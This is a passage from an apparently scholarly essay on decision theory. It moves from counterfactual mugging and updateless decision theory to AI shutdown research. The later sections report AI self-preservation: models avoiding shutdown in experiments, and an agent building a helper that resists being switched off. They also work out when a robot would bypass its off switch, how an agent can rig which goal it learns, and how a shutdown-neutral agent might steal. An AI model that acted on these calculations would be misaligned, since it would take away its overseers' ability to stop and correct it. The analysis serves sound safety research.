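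That explains why the causal agent does worse, but both agents start with the same three boxes and the same right to refuse the swap. The reply is therefore less convincing than in Newcomb's problem, where someone who takes both boxes can say that the million was never there.

Evidential decision theorists don't always come out ahead, though. Meacham discusses an example by Frank Arntzenius in which an agent must bet on each of ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win.

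The causal agent ignores her, always backs the Yankees and makes $7 on average. The evidential agent would rather win $2 if it is going to win and lose $1 if it is going to lose, so it backs the Red Sox every time and loses $7 on average. Before hearing any predictions, the evidential agent would pay to commit itself to backing the Yankees. So a predictor can make agents who follow either theory lose money, and switching to the evidential theory would protect the buyer from this seller but not from every bad bet.

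### When binding helps

The buyer might say his real problem is that he can't bind himself. Arntzenius and colleagues say this about Eve, who takes every piece of Satan's apple and loses her place in Eden. If she could bind herself to taking only the first ten pieces, she would end up with about 0.999 instead of −9, so she should be willing to give up almost 10 for that ability.

Eve can't get the same result by planning to stop, because after the tenth piece the eleventh will still be worth having. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to an infinite line of advisers in separate rooms, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 wants only what is best for Eve and can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The others reason the same way, so Eve takes every piece and is expelled.

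The binding also has to be extremely reliable. Suppose that after Eve resolves to stop, she has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece. With infinitely many pieces left, she is practically certain to give in infinitely often and be expelled anyway.

Satan makes no money from Eve, but in another of their examples, Ivan makes money from Bill. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill an infinite list of bets. On the first bet, Bill wins $3 if tails first comes up on toss 1 and loses $1 if it never comes up. On the second, he wins $9 if tails first comes up on toss 2 and loses $4 if it first comes up on toss 1. On the third, he wins $21 if it first comes up on toss 3 and loses $10 if it first comes up on toss 2, and so on.

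Every bet is favourable. The first is worth $1.50 on average, the second $0.25 and the third $0.125. But if Bill accepts them all, whenever he wins a bet he loses $1 more than that on the next one, so Ivan makes $1 whatever happens. If Bill could bind himself to accept only the first two, he would expect to make $1.75. His preferences are consistent, although some theorists would object that he puts no upper limit on how much he values money. That objection doesn't apply to Eve's case, since the whole apple is worth only 1 to her. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* concludes that agents in such infinite cases can fall victim to a money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

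Binding helps the buyer much less, and how much it helps depends on when he can do it. On Saturday, before the seller makes her prediction, he would bind himself to buy nothing, because that would affect what she predicts. By Monday, the boxes are already full or empty. If he could bind himself then, he would avoid paying the $0.20, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out. But under causal decision theory he would bind himself to buy whichever box seemed more likely to be full, and he would lose $0.25 on average. Meacham similarly points out that in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who can bind himself still ends up with only $1,000 if the predictor makes her prediction before he is born.

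The buyer's inability to bind himself is therefore a poor excuse. Meacham accepts that a bad result shouldn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But a buyer who follows evidential decision theory avoids this result by saying no on both days. Meacham thinks Eve could also stay in Eden without a lock if she followed a rule of acting as she would have bound herself to act. He therefore counts her loss against the standard theories too.

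## An agent who pays because of a policy chosen in advance

Meacham's rule for Eve, that she should act as she would have bound herself to act, can require an agent to pay money and get nothing back. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an honest predictor who tosses a fair coin. On heads, she gives the agent 10,000, provided she predicts that it would have paid her 100 on tails. On tails, she asks for the 100. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet her again.

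Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac12(10{,}000)+\tfrac12(-100)=4{,}950$$

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. After tails, paying is worth −100 and refusing is still worth 0. Nothing the agent does now can bring it the 10,000.

If the predictor is equally reliable about payers and refusers, paying is the better policy as long as she is right more than 50.5% of the time.

With advance notice, the agent could have made the kind of commitment Schelling describes. Nesov suggests a contract under which it would forfeit 1,000 for refusing to pay. But the agent had no notice, so if it pays, it does so without being forced.

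### Whether the payer has been exploited

A predictor who wanted to exploit people would not choose this game. When she tosses the coin, she expects to lose 4,950 to an agent that pays and nothing to one that refuses. The exchange looks like exploitation after tails because she is then 100 richer and the payer is 100 poorer.

The sure-loss test can't distinguish between the two policies, because paying does better after heads and refusing does better after tails. The other tests favour the payer. Its policy has the highest expected value before the toss, and it would not have paid anything for a contract binding it to that policy. Refusing has an expected value 4,950 lower, and an agent that refuses would, with advance notice, have paid up to that much to bind itself to paying.

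In a symmetrical variant, the predictor asks for 100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent 10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays in both cases ends up with 9,900 for certain. An agent that considers only what its payment will cause refuses in both cases and gets nothing, so it fails the sure-loss test. This supports paying in general, but in Nesov's game the agent that pays after tails never gets its money back.

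The payer is easy to exploit if the predictor might be lying, since anyone can claim to have tossed a coin and ask for 100. Suppose honest predictors ask only after tails, and liars always ask. Paying is then the better policy if the agent has more than about a 2% chance of meeting an honest predictor instead of a liar. That threshold is low, but liars would become more common if it became known that the agent pays.

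A reader of Nesov's post offered a more ordinary case. A company comes to your house with the last two tickets in a lottery, one of which will win 10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you for 100, and it loses. Several readers thought you should pay him back. Others pointed out that you still have to live next to him, and that he might have given you the prize even if you would not have repaid him for a losing ticket. Nesov's game has neither feature, so the neighbour's case may explain why paying feels right without justifying it.

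### Choosing a policy by the original odds

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells the agent to pay. An ordinary agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed and then picks the best act. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best by its prior, meaning the beliefs it had before observing anything, and does whatever that policy prescribes for its situation. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define the theory, the agent chooses

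$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;E_p(u\mid \text{it follows }\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, $u$ is utility and $p$ is the prior.

This agent can respond to what it sees. For example, its policy might be to press a red button when a red light comes on and a blue button when a blue light does. But it never drops an outcome from the calculation just because that outcome didn't happen. After tails, it still gives the 10,000 for heads a weight of one half.

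Dai's first version had the agent choose one response at a time, which could lead it to a worse result. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first press. It gets 10 for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it knows it is on its second press and thinks the chance that it pressed green before is less than one in three, it will press red. Dai fixed this by having the agent choose its whole policy at once, as in the formula.

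Unlike a resolute trader, which keeps to a plan it has made, an updateless agent keeps to the plan it would have made in advance, even if it had never heard of the problem. Its behaviour is therefore harder to defend as keeping one's word.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, defends a similar rule on other grounds. An agent following this rule, which Greene calls inceptive maximization, carries out the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning, rather than the act with the highest expected value now. Greene argues that rationality should help agents get what they want, and that ordinary maximizers do needlessly badly when others can reliably predict them. Nesov's game is a hard case for this argument because an agent that has seen tails gets more of what it wants by refusing to pay.

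### Commitment without a lock

Functional decision theory gives similar advice for a different reason. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators working out the same sum. If the sum had a different answer, both would display it, although neither affects the other. So an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting the effects on any prediction that depends on the same procedure.

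*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act, an agent has to both choose a rule instead of a single act and stop conditioning on what it has observed. Functional decision theory, as first defined, combines this updatelessness with a new notion of causality.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the theory with a case adapted from Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay her 1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind counts as a loss of 1,000,000 for the agent. Once in the city, causal and evidential agents see no reason to pay, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert, and they lose 990,000 on average. An agent that would pay loses only 10,990 on average, assuming the driver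 also judges honest agents with 99% accuracy.

An agent that follows functional decision theory pays without needing a contract. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Real commitments take foresight and often cost money. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calls the advantage of not needing them costless commitment. Parfit could reply, as he did about the man with the coconut, that it may be rational to become an agent that pays but irrational to pay.

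The guard who destroyed her key spent 10 to avoid losing 100. If the robber could predict her perfectly, she could have kept the key and saved the 10 by being someone who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can predict her victim this well. She starts a program that will ruin them both unless he pays, but only if she predicts that he will pay, so she never threatens someone who would refuse.

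But a robber may notice a melted key more easily than he can read a guard's mind. Suppose he has probability $q$ of noticing that the key is gone and probability $r$ of recognising a guard who would refuse. On average, the guard loses $10+300(1-q)$ if she destroys the key and $300(1-r)$ if she relies on her character. Destroying the key is better if $q$ exceeds $r$ by more than 1/30. Functional decision theory therefore makes the lock unnecessary only when others can read an agent's policy about as well as they can see a lock.

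An agent with a good policy also doesn't pay every predictor who asks. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, an honest predictor knows whether an agent's house has termites, which would cost the agent 1,000,000. She sends a letter asking for 1,000 if the house is sound and she predicts that the agent will pay, or if it has termites and she predicts that the agent won't. An evidential agent that gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house is sound. But paying can't get rid of termites, so a policy of paying costs the agent 1,000 whenever the house is sound and saves it nothing otherwise. The predictor is therefore exploiting the evidential agent. An onlooker would see both this agent and the payer in Nesov's game give money to a predictor for nothing, but only the payer in Nesov's game follows a policy that was optimal ex ante.

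The theory still has a serious gap. A decision procedure has a fixed output for each input, so asking what would happen if it gave a different output is like asking what would follow if 6,288 and 1,048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a framework that avoids this reasoning. Its agents treat their own actions as evidence about which universe they are in, including which policy they are running. The framework reproduces some of the theory's behaviour toward similar agents, but it is a form of evidential decision theory, so it may need some other protection against the termite letter.

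### When free information hurts

An agent that sticks to its policy after seeing tails may seem to be wasting information. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that shows why this would usually be a mistake. If an agent maximizes expected utility, getting free information before it chooses can't lower its expected utility:

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e_k)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a\mid e_k)$$

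Here the $e_k$ are the things the agent might learn. On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each $e_k$, while on the right it has to pick one act for all of them. The owner of the safe with two drawers gets 10 if it chooses without looking, and 11 on average if it first learns what is in the second drawer.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in unpublished notes from the 1920s. Skyrms also sets out the proof's assumptions, including that looking has no relevant effect on the world. This assumption fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry and so uses it up.

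A predictor can make looking costly even if looking changes nothing physical. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem offers an agent a look inside the opaque box and has allowed for this offer in her prediction. An evidential agent knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. Looking would therefore be evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the agent declines. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if both boxes were transparent, the agent would even pay for a blindfold.

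Causal agents can have reason to avoid information too. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a psychologist who has worked out which of two boxes an agent would pick and put $1 in that one. The agent can simply pick a box and expect to get the dollar. Someone offers it a note that names the full box and is right 90% of the time. An agent that reads the note will follow it and can expect only $0.90.

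In games, other players react to what a player knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains that a player can therefore prefer less accurate information, and illustrates this with two competing manufacturers. Most players in Poulsen and Roos's experiment likewise learned not to look at an opponent's demand if the opponent would know they hadn't looked.

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a common defence of Good's principle, which is that the information in every apparent exception is not really free. That may be true, but the principle then gives little guidance on dealings between people who can predict or watch each other, where information is often not free in the required sense.

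Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, suggest that, instead of looking first, an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. The agent chooses among all the ways its act could depend on the answer, including not at all. This only adds options, so the best one can't be worse than the best it had before. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. For example, it could program a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of.

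An updateless agent follows a policy chosen in advance, so it doesn't need to avoid looking in the boxes. It can see that both are full and still take only one. Looking could hurt it, though, if somebody punished it for looking at all.

### Responding to others without being steered

Letting one's actions depend on information still has a drawback when other agents can exploit the dependence. Suppose two drivers are heading toward each other. If only one of them swerves, she loses 10 and the other gains 10. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If both swerve, nobody gains or loses.

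A responsive driver swerves if the other car keeps coming, so she never crashes. But anyone who knows this can go straight and take 10 from her. A driver who is committed to going straight gains 10 against a responsive driver and loses 100 against another committed one. Let $p$ be the probability that the other driver is responsive, and suppose that two responsive drivers both swerve. Committing is the better policy when

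$$10p-100(1-p)>-10(1-p),\quad\text{that is, when }p>0.9$$

If $p$ is 0.95, committing is worth 4.5 and responding is worth −0.5. If $p$ is 0.8, committing is worth −12 and responding is worth −2. So how responsive a driver should be depends on what she believes about other drivers.

She can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, so does her driving, and the other driver can exploit this as before. Otherwise, she has only chosen a fixed policy in advance.

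She could also try to discourage bullies by going straight slightly more than one time in eleven against a committed driver. He then loses on average and would have done better to swerve. But if he can't predict her policy or won't change course, she loses about 18 on average, instead of the 10 she would lose by always swerving. Whether the policy is good again depends on whom she expects to meet.

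### The race to commit first

Each driver wants to commit before the other does, as the guard and the robber did. Agents that can predict each other can start this race without sending a message. If one driver thinks carefully about the other, she may conclude that he will go straight, and then her best response is to swerve. She may wish she had committed before working this out, so she has a reason to commit early, when she has hardly thought about the problem.

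If both drivers start out 95% sure that the other is responsive, both commit to going straight and they crash, even though each followed a policy that was optimal given its prior beliefs.

Defenders of updateless decision theory reply that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it will react only in ways it would have approved beforehand. That is right, but the agent still has to decide which reactions to approve, using whatever beliefs it has at the time. Some defenders also expect very capable agents to find ways of coordinating, but greater ability may not be enough, because an agent's opponents may be equally capable.

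### Agents that would not rewrite themselves

*Two Types of Updatelessness*, a short note by Abram Demski, separates cases by who benefits from following a policy. In what Demski calls all-upside cases, the policy benefits the agent in the situation it is actually in. One example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can simulate the predictor. If the agent uses the simulation to justify taking both boxes, the predictor will have predicted this and left the opaque box empty.

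Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case. The benefit goes to a possible version of the agent that saw heads, and the agent that pays no longer believes that version is real. Whether the trade is good depends entirely on the prior. Someone could therefore refuse to pay in Nesov's game and still accept the argument for choosing by policy when the agent itself gains.

The argument for paying in mixed cases too is that an agent that doesn't pay would choose to become one that does if it learned about Nesov's game before the toss and could rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues study which agents would leave themselves unchanged, partly because they want self-modifying AI systems to keep their safety properties.

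They prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy by its prior never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that problems are fair, meaning that an agent's results depend only on how it behaves. Any policy that includes a self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without one. The assumption excludes, for example, a robber who spares only guards whose brains have visible signs of surgery.

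In fair problems, then, the updateless agent passes the time-consistency test with respect to changes to itself. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this, because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and so never has to trust a later self. Real agents have to do new thinking as they go.

They therefore prove another theorem for agents that choose one response at a time and know the rule they will use later, but not the response it will produce. This theorem requires the stronger assumptions that each modification can change only one response and that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

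### Whose prior counts, and from when

These theorems show that an updateless agent is content with its policy, judging by its own prior, but not that the prior is any good. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a response to Nesov's post, asks where the probability of one half in the calculation comes from. The agent first heard about the game after the coin had landed tails, so it never knew about the game while giving tails a probability of one half. The 4,950 is therefore the value of the policy to an earlier self that the agent has to imagine.

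The best policy also depends on what the earlier self expected to meet. Another reader of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, who gives 10,000 to any agent that would have refused to pay the first one. If the agent will meet one of the two, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the second is below about 33%. The agent has now met the first, but a policy based on its earlier prior still has to allow for both. The agent may reasonably have considered the second predictor far-fetched, in which case it should pay.

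Using the predictor's prior wouldn't solve the problem. If the predictor thought heads was likely and the agent had always thought it almost impossible, her opinion would give the agent no obvious reason to pay.

Sometimes the details of the problem determine which evidence the agent should use. Demski and colleagues consider a coin of unknown bias, with stakes of 10 and 100, and let the agent watch some practice tosses. If the agent starts out thinking every degree of bias is equally likely and then sees 18 tails in a row, it should put the chance of another tails at 0.95.

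If the predictor bases her reward on what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use those tosses as evidence and refuse, because paying is worth 5 − 9.5 = −4.5. If she instead bases the reward on how likely the agent was to pay, averaged over all the practice tosses it could have seen, the agent should pay even after seeing 18 tails.

This is harder to apply to mathematics. Instead of flipping a coin, the predictor might use whether some very large number is prime. An agent that has worked out the answer is like one that has already seen the coin. But an agent that has barely started thinking may have almost arbitrary beliefs, and would be foolish to let them fix its behaviour for good. Demski sees no clear line between thinking too little before choosing a policy and thinking too much.

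An agent can guard against a bad prior by not relying on a single one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that judge each policy by its worst result across a set of possible environments and choose the policy whose worst result is best. Suppose such an agent plays Nesov's game and thinks the chance of tails could be anything from 50% to 98%. Paying is worth least at 98%, where its value is −98 + 200 = 102, so the agent pays. If it thinks the chance could be as high as 99.9%, paying could be worth about −90, so it refuses.

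This agent still has to decide which possibilities to take seriously, and its caution makes it predictable. On the road, it always chooses to be responsive, because it can then lose at most 10 instead of 100. It never crashes, but any committed driver can make it lose 10.

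## Machines that accept a switch or restrict themselves

The people who build a machine may want it to give way to them, at least when they try to switch it off, even though always giving way is a disadvantage on the road. A machine that allows this gives up control over whether it finishes its work. It may have good reason to do so, because the person at the switch may have information that the machine lacks.

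### A robot that waits for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the person about the plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

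Suppose the robot's plan has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −15. Acting at once is worth 6 − 6 = 0 on average, the same as switching off. If she knows whether the plan is good and always decides correctly, waiting for her decision yields 10 when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, an average of 6. The robot therefore waits. If its switch were broken, it would give up as much as 6 in expected value to repair it.

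Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. As in Good's theorem about free information, waiting helps because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good before it does anything irreversible. But the robot has to treat the switch as evidence. If lightning were just as likely to trip the switch under a good plan as under a bad one, waiting would be worth 0, because the robot would learn nothing about the plan from a shutdown.

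People make mistakes, of course. If she decides wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e)(10)-0.4\,e\,(15)=6-12e$$

Waiting has no benefit once $e$ reaches 0.5, because her decision is then no better than a coin toss. The robot tolerates this much error because it has no idea whether to act. If it were 90% sure that the plan was good, acting at once would be worth 7.5 and waiting 9 − 10.5$e$, so it would bypass her if she erred more than one time in seven. If it were completely sure, it would bypass her if there were any chance of her making a mistake. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

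A constant error rate is a simplification. In their own model, the person errs less often when more is at stake, and lets a plan worth $U$ go ahead with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a higher $\beta$ means a less reliable person. If $\beta$ is 5, she allows the good plan 88% of the time and the bad one only 5% of the time, and waiting is worth about 5.

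A designer could make the robot keep its switch more often by making it less sure than its evidence warrants. But such a robot is worse at picking plans to propose, and the loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from.

The robot that waits passes all three tests when the person is reliable. Its policy is the best available given its beliefs, and it has no reason to use resources to restrict its later choices, because its later self will also want to wait. When it uses resources to repair the switch, it does so to benefit from her judgment. She does not exploit it by switching it off, because it wants what is best for her.

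This result depends on her being the robot's only source of information. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the plan is good, lowering its payoff by 1, and then decide. Its expected payoff would be 5, so it would do this if she erred more than one time in twelve.

### When each side knows something

Later versions of the game deal more explicitly with what the person knows and the robot doesn't. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance first determines the plan's value, about which the robot has only a belief. The paper restates Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' earlier result that a robot needs the right amount of uncertainty. A robot that is too certain and knows that the person is irrational has less reason to let her switch it off, but one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful to her.

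*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who sends a robot a message about her preferences before it acts. The robot uses the message to estimate what she wants, then acts, does nothing or defers to her. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is still uncertain about what she wants after her message, and even that may not be enough.

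In both versions, only she has private information. A robot may also know something that she doesn't, such as a safeguard that makes a dangerous-looking plan safe. She might then stop a good plan even though her reasoning is perfect, and for the robot this is no different from a mistake. A robot that was 90% sure its plan was good would bypass her if she stopped every bad plan but also stopped more than one good plan in six for this reason. It would do better to show her the safeguard, if it could.

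### A robot that blocks its own path

Other machines restrict themselves for much worse reasons. Designers sometimes penalise a robot for side effects, and one way to measure these is by how much the robot's actions change its ability to achieve other goals. Armstrong showed that such a penalty can lead a robot to give up reward in order to limit what it can do later.

His robot gets a reward for reaching a blue button, but its penalty depends on a red button that it isn't trying to press. At each step, it works out how much reward it could get if it now headed for the red button instead. It compares this with what it could have got by heading there after standing still for that step. The penalty equals the difference, whether the robot's move raised or lowered the amount.

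Suppose the blue button is worth 200, the red button would be worth 100, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, so the option of pressing it is worth 100 × 0.9⁷ = 47.8. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red one. Along the way, the option's value rises to 72.9 and then falls back to 47.8, and the robot incurs a penalty for both changes. It could take a long detour instead, but moving away from the red button also counts as a side effect.

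The robot's one other option is to block itself from moving south, toward the red button, for the next 40 turns. It is penalized once for the resulting drop in its chance of pressing the button, from 47.8 to about 1. It then can't press the button from any position until the block ends, so it can walk past without further penalty.

| Plan | Reward after delay | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
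| Direct route | 86.1 | 50.1 | 36.0 |
| Long detour | 1.6 | 87.2 | −85.6 |
| Block itself, then direct route | 86.1 | 46.8 | 39.3 |

The robot blocks itself, and would give up another 3 for the chance to do so. (The figures depend on how fast rewards shrink. At 5% a step, the direct route would be cheaper than the block.)

This robot fails the time-consistency test for a different reason than the saver did. She locked up her money because she would otherwise have spent it, but the robot would never have pressed the red button and still gives something up to remove that option. By its own reward it makes no mistake, since 39.3 is the highest total it can get, and it passes the other two tests.

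In that way the robot resembles the owner who paid to get rid of a key that was costly to guard. But guarding a key has a real cost, while the penalty is only a number the designers chose to represent side effects. The robot takes the same route past the red button as before, and makes itself less capable just to lower that number. This is a good reason to call the behaviour a defect, though the defect is in the penalty, not in how the robot chooses.

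According to Armstrong, the problem arises because the penalty depends on the best the robot could do with the actions it has, so removing an action can change the penalty. A reader of his post suggested that an outside judge could calculate the penalty as if the robot had never restricted itself, which would make the block useless. But if the judge believed whatever the robot said about its future actions, the robot could promise always to follow the policy with the lowest penalty, and the judge would stop counting the actions the robot had ruled out.

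### An agent that chooses its own lesson

The robot at the switch treats a person's decision as evidence about an already settled question, whether the plan is good for her. Some machines learn their goal from people while pursuing it, and then a person's answer may determine what the goal is. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what can go wrong if the machine can influence that answer.

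In their example, a child asks one parent which career to take up and follows the answer. The child knows that its mother will say banker and its father will say doctor. For simplicity, the banker goal gives a score of 10 and the doctor goal a score of 1 whichever parent the child asks, except that asking its mother subtracts 1 from the score.

| | Score by the banker goal | Score by the doctor goal | Goal it adopts | Score by that goal |
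|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks its mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Asks its father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The child asks its mother because 9 is more than 1, even though asking its father would have scored 1 more by either goal. It chooses the worse policy because it judges each policy by the goal that policy will give it. If the two goals count as the possible states, the child fails the sure-loss test. The loss doesn't require an adversary, although a mother who charged 1 for her advice could make a profit.

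The simplification may look suspicious, since a child who trains as a doctor would presumably do badly as a banker. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem in a computer version, where an agent moves around a small grid. One square holds money worth 10 by the banker goal, and another holds a stethoscope worth 1 by the doctor goal. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the score. The agent knows that its mother will say banker, and it could reach the money in one turn, which would score 9.9 by that goal. But until it asks a parent, it gives the two goals equal weight and values that move at only 4.9. So it walks to its mother first, hears the answer it already knew, and ends up with 9.5, having wasted 0.4 by either goal.

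If both parents are going to say doctor, the agent avoids asking them. Taking the money before asking is worth 4.9 by its mixed goal, but after asking, the most it could get is less than 1. So it takes the money, which scores −0.1 by the goal both parents would have given it. It could have scored 0.9 by that goal if it had gone straight to the stethoscope.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change, on average, which goal it will learn. They prove that if the process isn't riggable, the agent never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse for every goal. With a riggable process, the agent may still avoid such policies, but the goals can always be replaced with others that would make it choose one.

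Preventing rigging isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want its own side to lose instead. Its goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process isn't riggable. The agent makes the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

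A stronger requirement is that the goal depend only on facts the agent can't affect. For instance, designers could tell the agent to pursue whatever goal they would have written down an hour later if they had never turned it on. The agent could still forge a note, but the note wouldn't be evidence of what they would have written.

This solution requires designers to work out a lot in advance, including exactly what counts as asking a parent. If people can instead change an agent's goal while it is running, Armstrong and colleagues think that any process for doing so will almost certainly be riggable. The off switch could have the same problem. If a robot's goal is to get a person's approval, rather than to do what is good for her, it has a reason to talk her into approving a bad plan.

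### Whether machines resist a switch today

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that anyone has shown it is hard to build a capable machine that would let people switch it off before it caused a catastrophe. The most thorough experiment he discusses is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rates fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4.

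Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut down, so some of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on. In a dangerous situation, an urgent request to stop would be evidence that continuing could be disastrous, as in the off-switch game.

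That argument works only if the machine cares about what the person is trying to prevent. Designers also need a safeguard for a machine whose training has given it the wrong goals.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes such a safeguard. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, ending when it shuts down. The agent can rank two lives of the same length, perhaps by how many paperclips it makes in each, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however much one of them improves. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, like those of the trader with the watch and the violin.

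With some further assumptions, Thornley proves that such an agent never gives anything up to shift the chances between an earlier and a later shutdown. An ice-cream shop where a spinning wheel picks your flavour illustrates the main assumption. If you have no preference between any of the flavours, you won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel.

Suppose an agent has to summarise a legal case and will get a score out of 10. It may have to shut down early, which would make its summary worse. It could spend time writing a script that makes an early shutdown less likely, but this would lower its score by 2 points no matter when it shut down.

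| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Writes the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that wanted the highest average score would write the script. A neutral agent compares the scores for each shutdown time separately, finds that doing nothing is better in both cases, and doesn't interfere with its shutdown. The guard would have kept her key if she had reasoned this way, since destroying it made her worse off whether or not the robber threatened her. Thorstad makes a similar comparison with a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be richer that way, whether or not he goes to jail.

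Thornley accepts that a neutral agent ignores how its actions affect when it will shut down, because it is designed to. It behaves roughly as you would if you were certain that nothing you did could change your chance of dying at any moment. You would still have reason to save for retirement, and similarly the agent can still make long-term investments for its user.

The agent might also have a reason to bind itself. Suppose it has already earned $2 and a coin is about to be tossed. If the coin lands heads, the agent will keep running until a late shutdown but earn nothing more. If it lands tails, the agent has an 80% chance of being shut down early, and will earn another $3 if it isn't. Before the toss, the agent could build a helper that would resist shutdown after tails, cutting the chance of an early shutdown to 20%.

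With or without the helper, the agent has earned $2 if it shuts down early. But the helper raises the average for a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, because more late shutdowns now follow tails. If the agent gives the two shutdown times equal weight, it would pay up to about $0.42 for the helper. Once the coin had landed tails, though, it wouldn't pay anything to resist. It therefore fails the time-consistency test, because it would pay now for something its later self would refuse to pay for. Thornley expects that such arrangements will usually cost too much to be worthwhile, and that people can make them more expensive.

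### Whether neutrality invites exploitation

Thornley's agents have incomplete preferences, so a dealer might try a money pump on them. Thornley replies that the agents can avoid this by keeping to a plan. Gustafsson doubts that doing so is rational, but this matters little to an engineer, who only needs an agent that can be trained to do it.

Planning doesn't prevent every bad choice. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 for its user by honest work or $2 by theft. Honest work carries a 1% chance of an early shutdown, and theft a 99% chance. If the agent avoids an early shutdown, it earns another $100, whichever option it chose. Honest work is worth about $100 on average and theft about $3. But theft brings in $1 more whether the shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent steals.

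A rival could use the same weakness without involving the agent in theft, by paying it $1 extra to do something that would almost certainly get it shut down. Its user would lose about $97 on average. The agent would be no worse off by its own preferences, because it has no preference between a short life and a long one, so the rival would be exploiting the user through the agent.

Thornley replies that because the agent doesn't resist shutdown, people can stop it after a bad choice and retrain it to count theft as a cost. That works against tricks its users have noticed, but a rival may find a new trick before they do. Neutrality about when it is shut down does help the agent against threats. If a robber threatened to switch it off unless it paid him, it would refuse, because paying would leave it with less money no matter when it was shut down.

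### Training agents to be neutral

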